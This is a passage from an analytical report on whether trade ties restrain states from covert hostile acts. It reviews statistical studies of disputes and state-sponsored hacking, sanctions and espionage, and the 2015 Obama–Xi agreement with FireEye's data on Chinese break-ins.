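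They also report that a dispute reduces trade between the two countries by only 8 percent, which they take as a sign that the influence runs mainly from trade to peace. It also suggests that governments risk little trade when they start a minor dispute. In the invented example from the theory section, the attacker's ties with the victim were worth 100. If the victim discovered the sabotage and trade fell as it does after an average dispute, the attacker would lose 8. With an even chance of discovery, its expected loss would be 4. Serious sabotage might reduce trade more, because many disputes in the data stop short of force. Still, few open disputes come close to ending trade completely.

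A stronger method is to find something that changes trade but has no other connection with conflict. Feng and colleagues used the spread of air transport. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig had earlier tried the method in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), using tariff preferences for developing countries and a measure of how remote two countries are from other suppliers. When Ito reran their code, the tariff variable contained values such as 5 and 8, although it should only be 0, 1 or 2. After Ito corrected the error, neither variable predicted trade properly, and Ito gave up on the method.

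### Ito's results for different types of government

Ito examined the years 1976 to 2014, with 534,459 observations in the main model. Each observation is one country's conduct towards another in one year, so Russia's actions against Ukraine are recorded separately from Ukraine's against Russia. The model compares each pair of countries with itself at other times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as distance and old enmities. It also controls for anything that affected a country's relations with all others in a given year, such as a recession or a more belligerent leader. This comparison is demanding, but it cannot rule out the possibility that a quarrel between two particular countries both reduces their trade and leads to a dispute.

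Ito then lets the effect of trade vary by whether each of the two governments is democratic, authoritarian or hybrid. The table uses the coefficients to show how the number of disputes per 10,000 observations changes when trade doubles. The average is about 44 disputes per 10,000 observations, of which about 23 involve the use of force or war.

| Pair of governments | All disputes | Use of force or war |
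|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Democracy and authoritarian state | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Democracy and hybrid | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Two hybrids | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Hybrid and authoritarian state | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Two authoritarian states | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Between democracies, doubling trade prevents about 3.4 disputes per 10,000 observations, or 8 percent of the overall average. This is much less than the 30 percent that Feng and colleagues estimated. (Ito's text gives a slightly larger effect because Ito treats the coefficient on the logarithm of trade as the effect of a doubling.) Between a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as the United States and China, the reduction is about a quarter as large, or 2 percent of the average. Between two authoritarian states, the estimate is an increase in disputes, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

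Leaving out oil and gas barely changes these results, but adding past trade changes them more. When the model includes trade from the current year and the two previous years, the combined effect for a democracy and an authoritarian state is about 4 percent of the effect for two democracies. When Ito also dropped runs of three or more consecutive years of disputes, which removed only 365 observations, the combined effect for these mixed pairs became slightly positive. The estimate is weak support for any claim about the United States and China because removing so few observations changes its sign.

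Supply chains look more promising than total trade as a deterrent. Ito instead measured how much of each country's output goes into the other's exports, relative to GDP. Closer links again went with fewer disputes, and here mixed pairs kept about 59 percent of the effect found between democracies, or 80 percent for the use of force and war. The result for mixed pairs matters more for two countries that manufacture so much together, though Ito stresses the one for democracies. Perhaps a government can replace a customer more easily than a component its factories need.

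Another of Ito's tests points the other way. It multiplies a country's trade with a partner by a measure of how concentrated its trade is overall, since a country with few other partners would presumably find lost trade harder to replace. Democracies that were more dependent in this sense started fewer disputes, but more dependent authoritarian states started more in all three versions of the test. Ito describes the deterrent effect as "attenuated" for authoritarian states, but the coefficients more than cancel it. The test does not distinguish between democratic and authoritarian targets, so it is only indirect evidence about how China would treat the United States.

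Ito's explanation is that voters and companies can punish a democratic government for fighting an important trading partner, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable elections. If so, a democracy should also be less restrained when it acts covertly, because voters cannot punish an operation they do not know about. The estimates are averages over many pairs of countries, most of them very different from two nuclear powers that trade heavily, and the United States and China supply at most 78 of the observations. Ito also wanted to study foreign investment but could not find figures by partner country for authoritarian states such as China and Russia, so the results do not show whether cross-ownership restrains governments.

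### What counts as a dispute

All of these studies depend on coders who decide which events to include. The standard dataset, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, requires the threat or force to be "explicitly directed" at another state. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, say more plainly that the act must be "deliberate, overt, government-sanctioned, and government-directed". The word "overt" excludes covert sabotage by definition. Oneal and Russett acknowledge this in a footnote that lists covert operations among the things their dispute data omit.

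*The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) follows earlier coding practice with some changes. Its codes cover threats to use force, blockade or declare war; displays of force such as alerts, mobilisations and border violations; and uses of force such as seizures, attacks, clashes and battles. It has no code for breaking into a computer network, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish theft of files from pre-positioning (leaving a way back in) or sabotage (corrupting results).

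An unexplained factory explosion is hard to record in the dataset because every entry must name two states. Coders can record a "clash" when it is unclear who attacked first, but only if they know which two countries were fighting. The dataset also usually omits covert support for an armed group, because Gibler and Miller exclude the actions of non-state forces. A government can therefore arm rebels in a trading partner's territory for years without the dataset recording a dispute, as long as its own forces stay out of the fighting.

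Late discovery also keeps some cases out of the data. Gibler and Miller leave out an action if they cannot establish the month it happened. That is reasonable for a border skirmish in 1890, but a program that falsifies an engineer's calculations may do its damage over many months, and the victim may never work out when it began. Late attribution alone does not necessarily exclude a case, since the Correlates of War Project revises old cases and changed 74 disputes in a single 2007 update. But a covert act does not become overt when it is discovered, and the dataset ends in 2014. It could not include fast16, the program that corrupted nuclear simulations, even if investigators identified its author.

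Attacks on private companies, which include most leading AI developers, raise a separate difficulty. The older coding rules count some actions by a state against another country's private citizens, but only if the victims' government protests. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for Protest-Dependent Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2014*, explain why they remove these "protest-dependent" cases from their own list of confrontations. If a government kept quiet to protect its trade, the older rule would leave the attack out of the data, and trade would appear to have prevented it.

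These rules make sense for studying threats, crises and wars because they select acts that governments mean others to see. Researchers need events that they can date and check against published records, and Maoz and colleagues point out that states also use such acts to signal their intentions.

### What this implies for hidden attacks

The regressions neither show nor refute that trade restrains covert action, because the dispute data do not count hidden acts. Suppose two countries commit 10 open and 40 hidden hostile acts against each other in one decade, and that open acts fall to 7 in the next, after their trade has doubled. Hidden acts might also fall by 30 percent, to 28, or they might rise to 43 because a hidden act replaced each abandoned open one. The dispute data would show the same 30 percent fall in both cases, so any regression based on them would give the same result.

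The studies may still support a cautious inference about secret attacks, which put the attacker's trade at less risk than open force does. If the greater risk does little to restrain governments in pairs like the United States and China, as most of Ito's estimates suggest, the smaller risk should restrain them even less. This inference applies only to losses from reprisals. An attack on a shared supply chain would also harm the attacker directly, and Ito's results for mixed pairs are strongest for supply chains.

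The inference could also fail because of nuclear weapons. They already give the United States and China a powerful reason to avoid open war, so trade may add little further deterrence. But they do much less to deter a hidden attack on a laboratory, so the fear of losing trade might matter more there than in open disputes.

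## Statistical studies of trade and state-sponsored hacking

The regressions on war leave out covert acts, but statistical studies of state-sponsored hacking include those that have been exposed. A few political scientists have compared counts of these acts with trade figures. Their work is the closest thing to a direct test of whether trade restrains hidden attacks, although it tests this much better for theft than for sabotage.

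### How researchers count covert operations

The most widely used source is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID). Its second version, which its compilers describe in Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, contains 433 operations that one state carried out against another between 2000 and 2020. The compilers use public sources and support each entry with a news article and a technical report. One entry can cover many break-ins if they belong to the same operation. To keep the work manageable, the compilers include only pairs of states that are active rivals, and they leave out criminals and other non-state hackers.

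Espionage makes up 61 percent of the entries, or about 264 operations. Another 28 percent are simple disruptions, and 10.7 percent, or about 46, are degradation, the compilers' term for more serious damage and the category closest to sabotage. That is about two cases a year over 21 years among all the world's rivals, too few for a regression to separate the effect of trade from the peculiarities of a few feuds. None of the main results on trade concerns degradation alone.

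The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) covers a broader range of incidents. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, gathered from more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts. According to EuRepoC's *Methodology*, an incident qualifies if it hit a political or state target, had a state or a political motive behind it, or became a political issue. Since February 2023, the project has also included every reported attack on critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. The dataset therefore mixes governments with other attackers, but it does not require the two countries involved to be rivals.

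### Trade in similar and different products

Two countries can trade products of different industries, such as oil for aircraft (inter-industry trade), or products of the same industry, such as cars for cars (intra-industry trade). *International trade and cyber conflict* (Akoto 2021) used DCID to examine the two separately. Inter-industry trade was associated with more state-sponsored attacks and intra-industry trade with fewer. A study of total trade alone would have combined these opposite associations.

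Akoto argues that the make-up of a country's trade reflects how much proprietary information it lacks. A country that sells ore and buys machine tools has more to learn from a toolmaker's files than one that both buys and sells machine tools. The effect of each kind of trade varies with its share of the total, so an extra dollar of intra-industry trade does not always restrain hacking by the same amount.

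On this account, a country steals less from a partner in intra-industry trade because there is less worth stealing, whether or not it fears losing the trade. In the condition set out in the theory section, the benefit of the attack has fallen, while the expected loss from reprisal may be unchanged. The same restraint may therefore not extend to sabotage. A saboteur who wants to delay a rival's project gains nothing from the rival's files, so a smaller information gap gives it no reason to hold back.

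*Who spies on whom?* (Akoto, 2024) compares pairs of countries around the world by the complexity of their products, which is high for a country that makes many things few others can make. Countries are significantly less likely to conduct economic espionage against each other as the complexity of their products diverges. The proposed reason is that a country has to be able to use what it steals. The design of a jet engine is of little use to a country with no aerospace industry, which would explain why economic espionage seems to involve only a small number of advanced economies.

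The two papers seem to contradict each other. In the first, intra-industry trade was associated with fewer attacks. Countries with similar industries tend to do a lot of this trade, but in the second paper, similar countries spied on each other more.

Both findings can hold if similar production and two-way trade have separate effects. Two countries can each build aircraft engines without selling any to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries with different industries have four thefts a decade, that having similar industries doubles the number, and that heavy two-way trade within those industries halves it. A similar pair would then have four thefts with that trade and eight without it. Theft would be most common between countries with the same advanced industries and little trade in them. The United States and China would be roughly in that position if they separated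 their technology sectors.

Complexity also differs from product mix. A country that specialises in medicines and one that specialises in aircraft may be equally complex, and all the trade between them could be inter-industry. Both papers would then predict a lot of espionage.

Another possible explanation is that the first paper covers state-sponsored attacks in general and the second covers only economic espionage. This seems weaker, because most of the operations in DCID are espionage and the first paper's theory is about acquiring information.

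In the first theory, a larger information gap gives a country more reason to steal, but in the second, a large gap in capability makes stolen information useless. Theft may peak at a moderate gap, when a country is far enough behind to learn something but close enough to use it. Testing this would require a single model that includes both the type of trade and the complexity gap, applied to the same country pairs and operations.

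### Export controls and theft

If losing access to a partner's goods encourages theft, the effect should be easiest to see where a government has forbidden its companies to sell. *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) tests whether countries under export sanctions spy more on the countries that impose them. The data cover 2001 to 2020 and contain 747,716 observations, each recording one country's conduct towards another in one year, of which the main model uses 711,044. The espionage counts come from DCID. The sanctions measure includes, but is not limited to, controls on advanced technology.

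In the main model, export sanctions are associated with 153 percent more recorded espionage. At that rate, a pair of countries that would otherwise have two recorded operations in a decade would have about five. The table gives the coefficients from all six versions of the model as percentages, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Version of the model | Increase in recorded espionage | 95% interval |
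|---|---|---|
| Main model | 153% | 19% to 435% |
| No correction for reverse causation | 158% | 34% to 397% |
| No adjustment for the year | 122% | 3% to 379% |
| Politically relevant pairs only | 187% | 32% to 525% |
| EuRepoC data on theft | 96% | 20% to 220% |
| Complete records only | 156% | 7% to 515% |

The estimates all point the same way, but the intervals are so wide that the true effect could be slight or very large.

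Espionage may cause sanctions, since a government that catches another country spying may well stop selling to it, and hostility could cause both. Yoo and Lee address these possibilities with a two-stage method. They first predict which countries are under export sanctions, using the previous year's sanctions, how similarly the two countries vote at the United Nations, how much the target depends on their trade, and how democratic both are. The residual, which is the part the prediction misses, may reflect something unobserved, such as a quarrel that is missing from the data. In the second stage they predict the number of espionage operations and include the residual as an extra variable. If the unobserved causes of sanctions also caused espionage, the residual should help to predict espionage, and including it should remove their influence from the estimate for sanctions.

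The residual was not a statistically significant predictor of espionage, which Yoo and Lee take as a sign that such causes are not distorting the result. This evidence is weak because the residual's coefficient is 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, so the data are also consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

The method also needs variables that affect espionage only through sanctions. Using trade dependence as one of them assumes that trade has no other effect on espionage, but a test of the commercial peace would have to determine whether it does. The other variables raise similar doubts. Countries that vote against each other at the United Nations probably have reasons to spy on each other whether or not either imposes sanctions, and last year's sanctions may have been a response to spying that continues.

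Another problem is that DCID only covers rivals, while Yoo and Lee include every pair of states in the world, so most pairs have no recorded espionage because nobody looked for any. Rivalry multiplies expected espionage by about 140 in the main model, but by about 23 with the EuRepoC data. The effect of sanctions remains with EuRepoC, at 96 percent, although that version also counts thefts by companies and other non-state hackers.

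Yoo and Lee also find little support in their main model for the idea that similar economies spy on each other more. A larger complexity gap is associated with less espionage, as Akoto found, but the estimate is not statistically significant. It is significant with the EuRepoC data, and Yoo and Lee suggest this is because private industrial spies care more about similarity than governments do. A simpler explanation is that EuRepoC has more incidents. The EuRepoC coefficient is slightly closer to zero (−0.240 against −0.302), but its standard error is less than half as large.

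The case studies include North Korea, whose cyber espionage was rare until 2012. In 2013 a United Nations resolution widened the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and Kim Jong-un called on his party to "break through the blockade". Over the next three years North Korean hackers stole blueprints for the F-15 fighter and documents on nuclear power plants. The timing fits the idea that trade restrictions encourage hacking, but North Korea's weapons programme could explain both the sanctions and the thefts.

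China fits the pattern less well. The sanctions database lists it as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, so the regression treats the years when Chinese hackers took data on the F-35 fighter as years without sanctions. Yoo and Lee point out that the United States tightened its controls on exports for Chinese military use in 2007, and that the first major technology theft in the data came in 2008. But American export controls on China had existed in various forms well before 2007, and one theft after one tightening is weak evidence that controls lead to theft.

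The result concerns theft as a substitute for buying. A country that can no longer buy advanced equipment may steal the designs, but it cannot obtain them by wrecking the factory. Export controls might still encourage sabotage because they leave the country they target with less trade to lose.

### When expected conflict shapes economic ties

Companies also choose their partners with conflict in mind, which would be a problem even if every attack were counted correctly. *Digital Interdependence and Power Politics* (Oppenheimer 2025) shows this for a kind of economic tie that governments hardly regulate. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, whose owners agree to carry one another's data. Oppenheimer counted these agreements between networks in 173 countries every month from 2010 to 2017 and compared each pair of countries before and after they signed a military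 treaty, such as an alliance or a non-aggression pact. The model also controls for anything that affected all of a country's agreements in a given month. Signing a treaty was associated with 58.5 percent more agreements between the two countries' networks.

The usual explanations for why trade follows politics fit these network links poorly. Governments commonly exempt the links from sanctions and charge no tariffs on data, consumers cannot boycott a route they never see, and 99.5 percent of the agreements have no written contract. Oppenheimer argues that network owners instead fear cyberattacks, which tend to follow political quarrels and can travel along the links. In 2022 the American network company Cogent dropped its Russian clients, saying it did not want its network used for "outbound cyberattack or disinformation".

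To test whether governments were directing the companies, Oppenheimer repeated the analysis for agreements involving state-owned networks, where official influence should be strongest. The increase was 48.4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the overall figure. Limiting the analysis to countries that already had physical connections also made almost no difference.

A regression that uses such links to predict attacks would attribute to the links a reduction that came from the companies' caution. Political disputes can bias a regression that uses trade in a similar way. After Australia's prime minister called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China put tariffs on Australian wine and barley, and Australia had a surge of cyberattacks that experts attributed to Chinese retaliation. The dispute caused both the fall in trade and the rise in attacks.

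Oppenheimer's evidence is about treaties, which make conflict less likely. It does not measure how networks respond to actual attacks. Oppenheimer doubts that anyone can measure this yet, because the data on attacks are too unreliable.

### Which attacks are missing

Oppenheimer's *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (2024) examines how long cyberattacks by or against the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took to become public. The delay depended on who the attacker was and on whether the attack exposed information, altered it or blocked access to it. Oppenheimer reasons that the attacks still missing from the record resemble the ones that took longest to surface, so they are least likely to be the work of non-state hackers or to have aimed to block access.

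The categories separate attacks on availability, such as shutting down a power station, which victims notice at once, from attacks on integrity, such as fast16, which can stay hidden for years. The incident data therefore probably cover obvious sabotage much better than the hidden kind that a government would choose against a trading partner. Oppenheimer concludes that there is significant doubt about whether researchers have measured restraint accurately.

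An attack enters a dataset only if the victim notices it, somebody publishes it, and someone connects it to a government. Yoo and Lee note that companies often keep quiet about attacks for fear of what investors will think. Commercial security firms publish many of the reports that researchers rely on, and *A tale of two cybers* found that these firms favour advanced threats to high-profile victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection. EuRepoC draws largely on Western news organisations and security companies, so it is likely to record Chinese operations against American firms more reliably than American operations against Chinese firms.

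Some of these gaps make trading partners seem to hack each other less than they do. A company with factories in the attacker's country has an extra reason to keep quiet about being hacked. DCID also covers only rivals, so combining it with worldwide trade figures gives allies a count of zero, even though allies spy on each other too. Rich allies do much of the world's intra-industry trade, so Akoto's 2021 result could partly reflect which pairs of countries DCID covers, if the analysis included pairs outside its list of rivals.

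Other gaps in the data make trade look more dangerous than it is. Advanced economies trade heavily and have the security firms to find intruders, so they discover more of the attacks on them. Uneven detection could also affect Akoto's 2024 result. If a sophisticated economy spied on a much simpler one, the victim would be less likely to discover the theft, and espionage would appear confined to similar countries.

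The finding on export sanctions is especially vulnerable to this problem. A government that hopes to keep trading has a reason to handle a theft quietly. Once it has imposed sanctions, it has less trade to protect and may want to publicise thefts to justify the sanctions. If a fifth of Chinese or North Korean operations became public before sanctions and half did afterwards, recorded espionage would rise by 150 percent without any additional thefts. That is almost exactly the increase that Yoo and Lee report. Nobody knows whether disclosure changes that much, but their controls would not detect it if it did.

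### Would cutting trade reduce espionage?

American officials have defended tariffs on China partly as a way to stop it from stealing technology. In the policy essay *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, Akoto answers that cutting trade ties will not make American innovations safer and might make them less safe. Akoto calls this answer "definitive", arguing mainly that technological rivalry drives espionage more than dependence does, and that rivalry continues when trade ends.

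The 2024 paper supports the first half of the claim. A tariff does not change what China's factories can make, at least not soon, so the industrial similarity associated with espionage would remain. It might grow over time, because China would try to build the industries whose products it could no longer buy, and American subsidies would bring back industries that had moved to China. According to Akoto's theory, both changes would make each country's secrets more useful to the other.

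The 2021 paper is harder to square with a blanket claim, because the effect depended on the kind of trade a country had. If inter-industry trade encourages attacks, cutting it might reduce them, while cutting intra-industry trade would do the reverse. If, hypothetically, 100 units of inter-industry trade added three attacks a decade and 100 units of intra-industry trade prevented two, ending both would leave one attack fewer, while ending only the intra-industry trade would leave two more. Because the effects in the paper also vary with the shares of trade, even the direction of the change is hard to predict for a particular country. Akoto concedes in the essay that there is some truth in the dependence motive, but this result supports a more qualified conclusion than the essay's.

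Yoo and Lee provide the best support for the suggestion that cutting trade could make espionage worse, despite the doubts about their method. Their result covers only export sanctions, so it is not evidence that tariffs have the same effect. A country whose own exports face a tariff can still buy the technology it wants. The essay's historical examples also involve countries that were denied technology or arms. South Africa, under sanctions in the 1980s, covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology, and Israel sought military technology by clandestine means when it faced arms embargoes in the 1960s. In the essay's modern example, hackers took trade secrets from the American solar company SolarWorld in 2012, and Chinese companies then developed competing products. That case illustrates rivalry well, but the two countries were trading too freely at the time for it to show what a break in trade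 would do.

A later study by Akoto examines which states hack persistently rather than occasionally. According to American University's summary, *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft*, sustained campaigns between 2000 and 2020 were concentrated among highly capable states, which rarely cut back once they had started. A state's openness to trade did not reliably predict whether it ran such campaigns. This counts against the idea that joining the world economy will by itself make a state give up hacking. But openness measures a country's trade with everyone, so the finding does not show whether a state with a permanent hacking force spares its most valuable partners.

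Akoto recommends better defences rather than trade barriers, along with innovation fast enough that stolen designs are out of date by the time a rival can use them. Better defences should help against both theft and sabotage. Faster innovation makes theft less rewarding, but it could give a rival that is falling behind a stronger reason to slow the leader down.

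## The 2015 Obama–Xi agreement on commercial hacking as a test

The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping can be used to study one government's decision about whether to stop hacking. Regressions on trade and hacking cannot isolate such a decision because they average over many pairs of countries. The United States let it be known that it was preparing sanctions over Chinese commercial hacking, and within weeks China promised not to do any. FireEye, an American security company, had records of Chinese break-ins from before and after the promise. The case is about theft, so it bears only indirectly on sabotage.

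### From exposure to the threat of sanctions

In 2011 the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies called Chinese actors the world's most active economic spies, but admitted that the agencies could not confirm who was behind the intrusions. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison 2019), a memorandum for the US Senate, reports that in February 2013 the security firm Mandiant documented spying on 141 companies in 20 industries since 2006. Mandiant traced the campaign to a group it called APT1, which it linked to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

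The Obama administration connected the theft with trade almost at once. In March 2013 the national security adviser, Tom Donilon, warned of the risk to trade relations and to the reputation of Chinese industry. In June, after meeting Xi, Obama said that continued theft would keep the economic relationship from reaching its full potential. When Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of America's own spying, public attention shifted away from China and Washington's leverage weakened, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), published after the company had bought Mandiant.

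In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers on 31 counts for hacking five companies and a labour union. The department had never before charged employees of a foreign government with commercial hacking. Eric Holder, the attorney general, said the administration would not tolerate any nation that tried to "illegally sabotage American companies", although the case was about stolen trade secrets and business information. In August prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology related to the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters.

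On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and organisations engaged in serious malicious hacking. When he announced it, he mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of computer networks as well as the theft of trade secrets. The order therefore covered some kinds of sabotage, which his later agreement with Xi left out.

By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi was due in Washington in September for a state visit, and some analysts thought he would cancel if the sanctions came first. The reports appear to have prompted China to send a high-level delegation for four days of talks. On 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese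 President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, and told business leaders he was preparing measures to show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September.

### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two sides agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual ...", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise covers only the theft of this information, by computer, for commercial advantage. "Knowingly" also leaves room for private hackers whose work officials don't know about, or can plausibly deny knowing about.

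| Act | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a company to give its designs to a competitor | Yes | Theft by computer for commercial advantage |
| Hacking the same company to help build a weapon | No | The purpose is military |
| Copying a government's personnel records | No | There is no commercial purpose |
| Paying an employee to carry out paper designs | No | Nobody used a computer |
| Hiding access in a power grid for use in a crisis | No | Nobody stole business information |
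| Corrupting a competitor's research data | No | This is damage, even if the purpose is commercial |

The last row matters most here because a government could secretly ruin a foreign company's research to help its own industry without breaking the agreement, even though the agreement condemns that motive.

The two countries did "welcome" a July 2015 United Nations report on how states should behave in cyberspace, which included findings on critical infrastructure. Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, a commentary on the summit, points out that they did not agree to implement those findings. It concludes that critical infrastructure and each country's government, military and intelligence organisations remained at risk. Companies outside the United States and China also had no protection.

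The agreement deliberately left out spying for national security, which the United States considered acceptable, unlike commercial theft. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, describes the agreement as the first time a Chinese leader had recognised that distinction. But neither president said where the line between the two lay. The aircraft technology in the Su Bin case was plainly military, but navigation software, which Chinese groups also sought, could help an army, an airline or a company that sells to both. An outsider usually cannot tell which without knowing who received the data.

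In The White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limited the promise to theft for commercial advantage, while Xi spoke of online theft of intellectual property without mentioning its purpose. Taken literally, Xi's version is broader, though an interpreter's translation of a summary is weak evidence of what China thought it had accepted. Xi had also told the Wall Street Journal shortly before that his government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form". A government that has always denied a practice can give it up without embarrassment. But the denial also raised the possibility, which Brookings considered, that Xi did not count the army's hackers as part of the "government" making the promise.

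The agreement provided for no inspections or penalties. The two sides agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Obama said that he would watch whether actions followed the words and that he could still impose sanctions for past as well as future hacking. A reporter asked Xi whether China would retaliate if Obama did. Xi replied that confrontation would bring losses to both sides, but he did not say whether China would impose sanctions in return.

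### FireEye's count of break-ins

The best public evidence of what happened next comes from FireEye's June 2016 report. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. It identified 262 compromises since early 2013, each a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries and territories.

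Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that the number of compromises active at one time fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. A 2017 FireEye article in The Cipher Brief gives intermediate figures of just over 30 active operations in early 2015 and around two dozen at the time of the agreement. The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and about 70 percent of the total drop came before they announced the agreement.

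FireEye concluded that the agreement had "locked in" a trend that was already well under way. But the count fell by about 60 percent in the 31 months before the pledge, and by roughly the same proportion in only eight months after it. The agreement may therefore have sped up the decline, if the last part of the curve is reliable.

That part is open to doubt, because a break-in that began in early 2016 and came to light in 2017 could not appear in a report published in June 2016. Suppose Chinese groups had 30 active compromises throughout, and FireEye had found 90 percent of those active eighteen months before publication but only a third of those active in the last month. It would have counted 27 and then 10, so a constant number would have looked like a steep fall. Late discovery is much less likely to explain the decline from 60 to 30, because FireEye had more than a year to find any missing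 cases.

The chart also counts compromises that were active in a given month, whenever they started. (If it counted new break-ins, the monthly figures would add up to far more than 262.) This count can fall because hackers enter fewer networks or because defenders remove them sooner. If hackers enter six networks a month and stay for ten months, about 60 compromises will be active at any time. If victims learn to remove them after five months, the figure drops to 30, even though hackers break in just as often. Companies had good reason to improve their defences after 2013, when Chinese hacking became front-page news.

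FireEye's data were also incomplete. They came from its investigations for clients, its monitoring service and its products, and FireEye acknowledged that its coverage varied by region with its customer base. A group would seem to have stopped if it moved from FireEye's customers to another company's. The same would happen if it adopted unfamiliar tools, until analysts connected it with China again. FireEye nevertheless thought its data gave a reasonable picture, and a company that sells protection against hackers has little commercial reason to report a decline in hacking.

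The promise bound only governments, but the 72 "China-based" groups may also have included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. FireEye doubted that the state directed or supported all of them to the same degree. Some of the decline may therefore have had nothing to do with the Chinese government, and some of the hacking that continued may not have violated the promise.

### What the hackers were still doing

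FireEye observed 13 China-based groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It is unclear whether these intrusions violated the pledge.

In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no data theft at any of them, although one of the groups had targeted a senior researcher's computer at a chip company in 2012. Another group had broken into an American software company in December 2012 and returned in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, probably to take them. It came back in early 2016 and looked at files from one of those projects, but transferred nothing. At an American aerospace company, a group explored the network, collected passwords and left a backdoor, a hidden way back in.

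FireEye described ten such episodes but did not report seeing intellectual property leave the network after the pledge in any of them. The nearest cases were a high-tech company where a group began gathering navigation data into compressed files, and a European consultancy where a group prepared to remove documents on technology used in American military projects. FireEye may have missed the removal of the data. But the pledge concerned theft for commercial advantage, and a break-in alone does not prove that anything was stolen, who received it or for what purpose.

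For the same reason, these cases are also weak evidence of compliance. A group that stopped copying files but kept its backdoor into a chip company would have honoured the agreement while keeping the access it needed to steal again or to do damage in a crisis.

### Why the break-ins fell

The threat of sanctions cannot have started the decline, which was under way by mid-2014. The sanctions order dates from April 2015, and the reports of imminent sanctions from that August. The threat could explain a further drop in the months before Xi's visit, though FireEye suggested that China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during the meeting. That would still be restraint for the sake of the relationship, but possibly only for a few months.

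Public exposure fits the start of the decline better, though the indictment fits it more closely than Mandiant's report does. Mandiant named the army unit in February 2013, and the count stayed high for more than a year. Prosecutors charged the five officers in May 2014, almost exactly when it began to fall. The charges did China little economic harm, but they showed that the United States could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them in court. Chinese officials may also have taken them as a warning that economic measures would follow. FireEye has some interest in the idea that exposure works, because it had bought Mandiant, but it listed exposure as only one of several causes.

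China may also have had domestic reasons to curb the hacking. Xi had been campaigning against corruption since taking power, and Chinese hacking groups, including government ones, were known for taking private work. The article in The Cipher Brief reports that some of the groups that targeted American companies were also targeting Chinese ones, and suggests that Xi saw them as rival centres of power. He took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, a few months before the decline, and at the end of 2015 the army placed its cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force. On this account, China promised to stop something Xi already wanted to stop. The article adds that China was trying to build innovative companies of its own, that stolen designs would discourage them from innovating, and that they would want other countries to respect their patents.

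The internal explanation accounts well for the decline's early start. It also fits FireEye's finding that the decline extended to 25 countries besides the United States, since the American threat gave China no direct reason to spare companies in Italy or Brazil. The evidence would be stronger if FireEye had charted American victims separately. They made up 69 percent of the total, so a large fall among them could have pulled the total down sharply even if the number elsewhere fell only slightly.

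FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in how the groups behaved. This counts against any theory that relies on an order from Xi, whether he gave it out of fear of sanctions or to assert his authority. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the replacements were built to avoid detection. A third stopped breaking into American organisations and moved on to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, using servers in the United States as staging posts.

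The second of these groups illustrates how the hackers may have become harder to detect. Segal reports that John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Dave Aitel, formerly of the US National Security Agency, expected better hackers to need fewer break-ins, since "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". If that is right, the number of compromises is a poor measure of how much China stole, because one valuable design can be worth more than many lesser ones.

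The third group illustrates a change of targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. This is weak evidence for the commercial peace, in which China would be sparing its more valuable trading partner, because Russia's military secrets were useful to China regardless of its relations with the United States, and the hacking of governments and companies around China's borders followed its disputes with its neighbours. One would also expect a shift from commercial theft to military spying if Xi were bringing hackers who had worked for themselves under the army's control.

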